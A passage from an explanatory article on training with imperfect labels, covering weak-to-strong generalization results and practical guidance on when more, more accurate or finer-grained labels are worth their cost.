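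Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because models learn so much about people during pretraining. The pretraining text also contained human-level answers, which may have made these tasks unusually easy.

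Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train too long on the supervisor's labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how a student can improve on weak labels by correcting wrong ones and by extending what it has learned to examples they don't cover.

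### When more, better or finer labels help most

More labels help most when labeling mistakes are random and accuracy is still rising with the size of the training set. A team can check whether accuracy is still rising by training on a quarter, half and all of its data. If accuracy has leveled off, more labels of the same kind will probably add little, though labels for rare cases may still help.

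Better labels help most when annotators make the same mistake or when the labels will serve as a test. For random mistakes in training data, the benefit depends on the initial error rate. By the formula above, cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% helps as much as collecting nine times as much data, while cutting it from 10% to 5% helps only as much as collecting about 27% more. At low error rates, labeling new items may therefore be cheaper than rechecking old ones.

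Finer labels help most when different failures need different remedies and annotators can reliably tell the failures apart. Before paying for the full set, a team can test whether annotators can do this by having two people apply the proposed categories to the same small sample. If developers would treat two categories the same way, separating them adds cost and borderline cases for no benefit.
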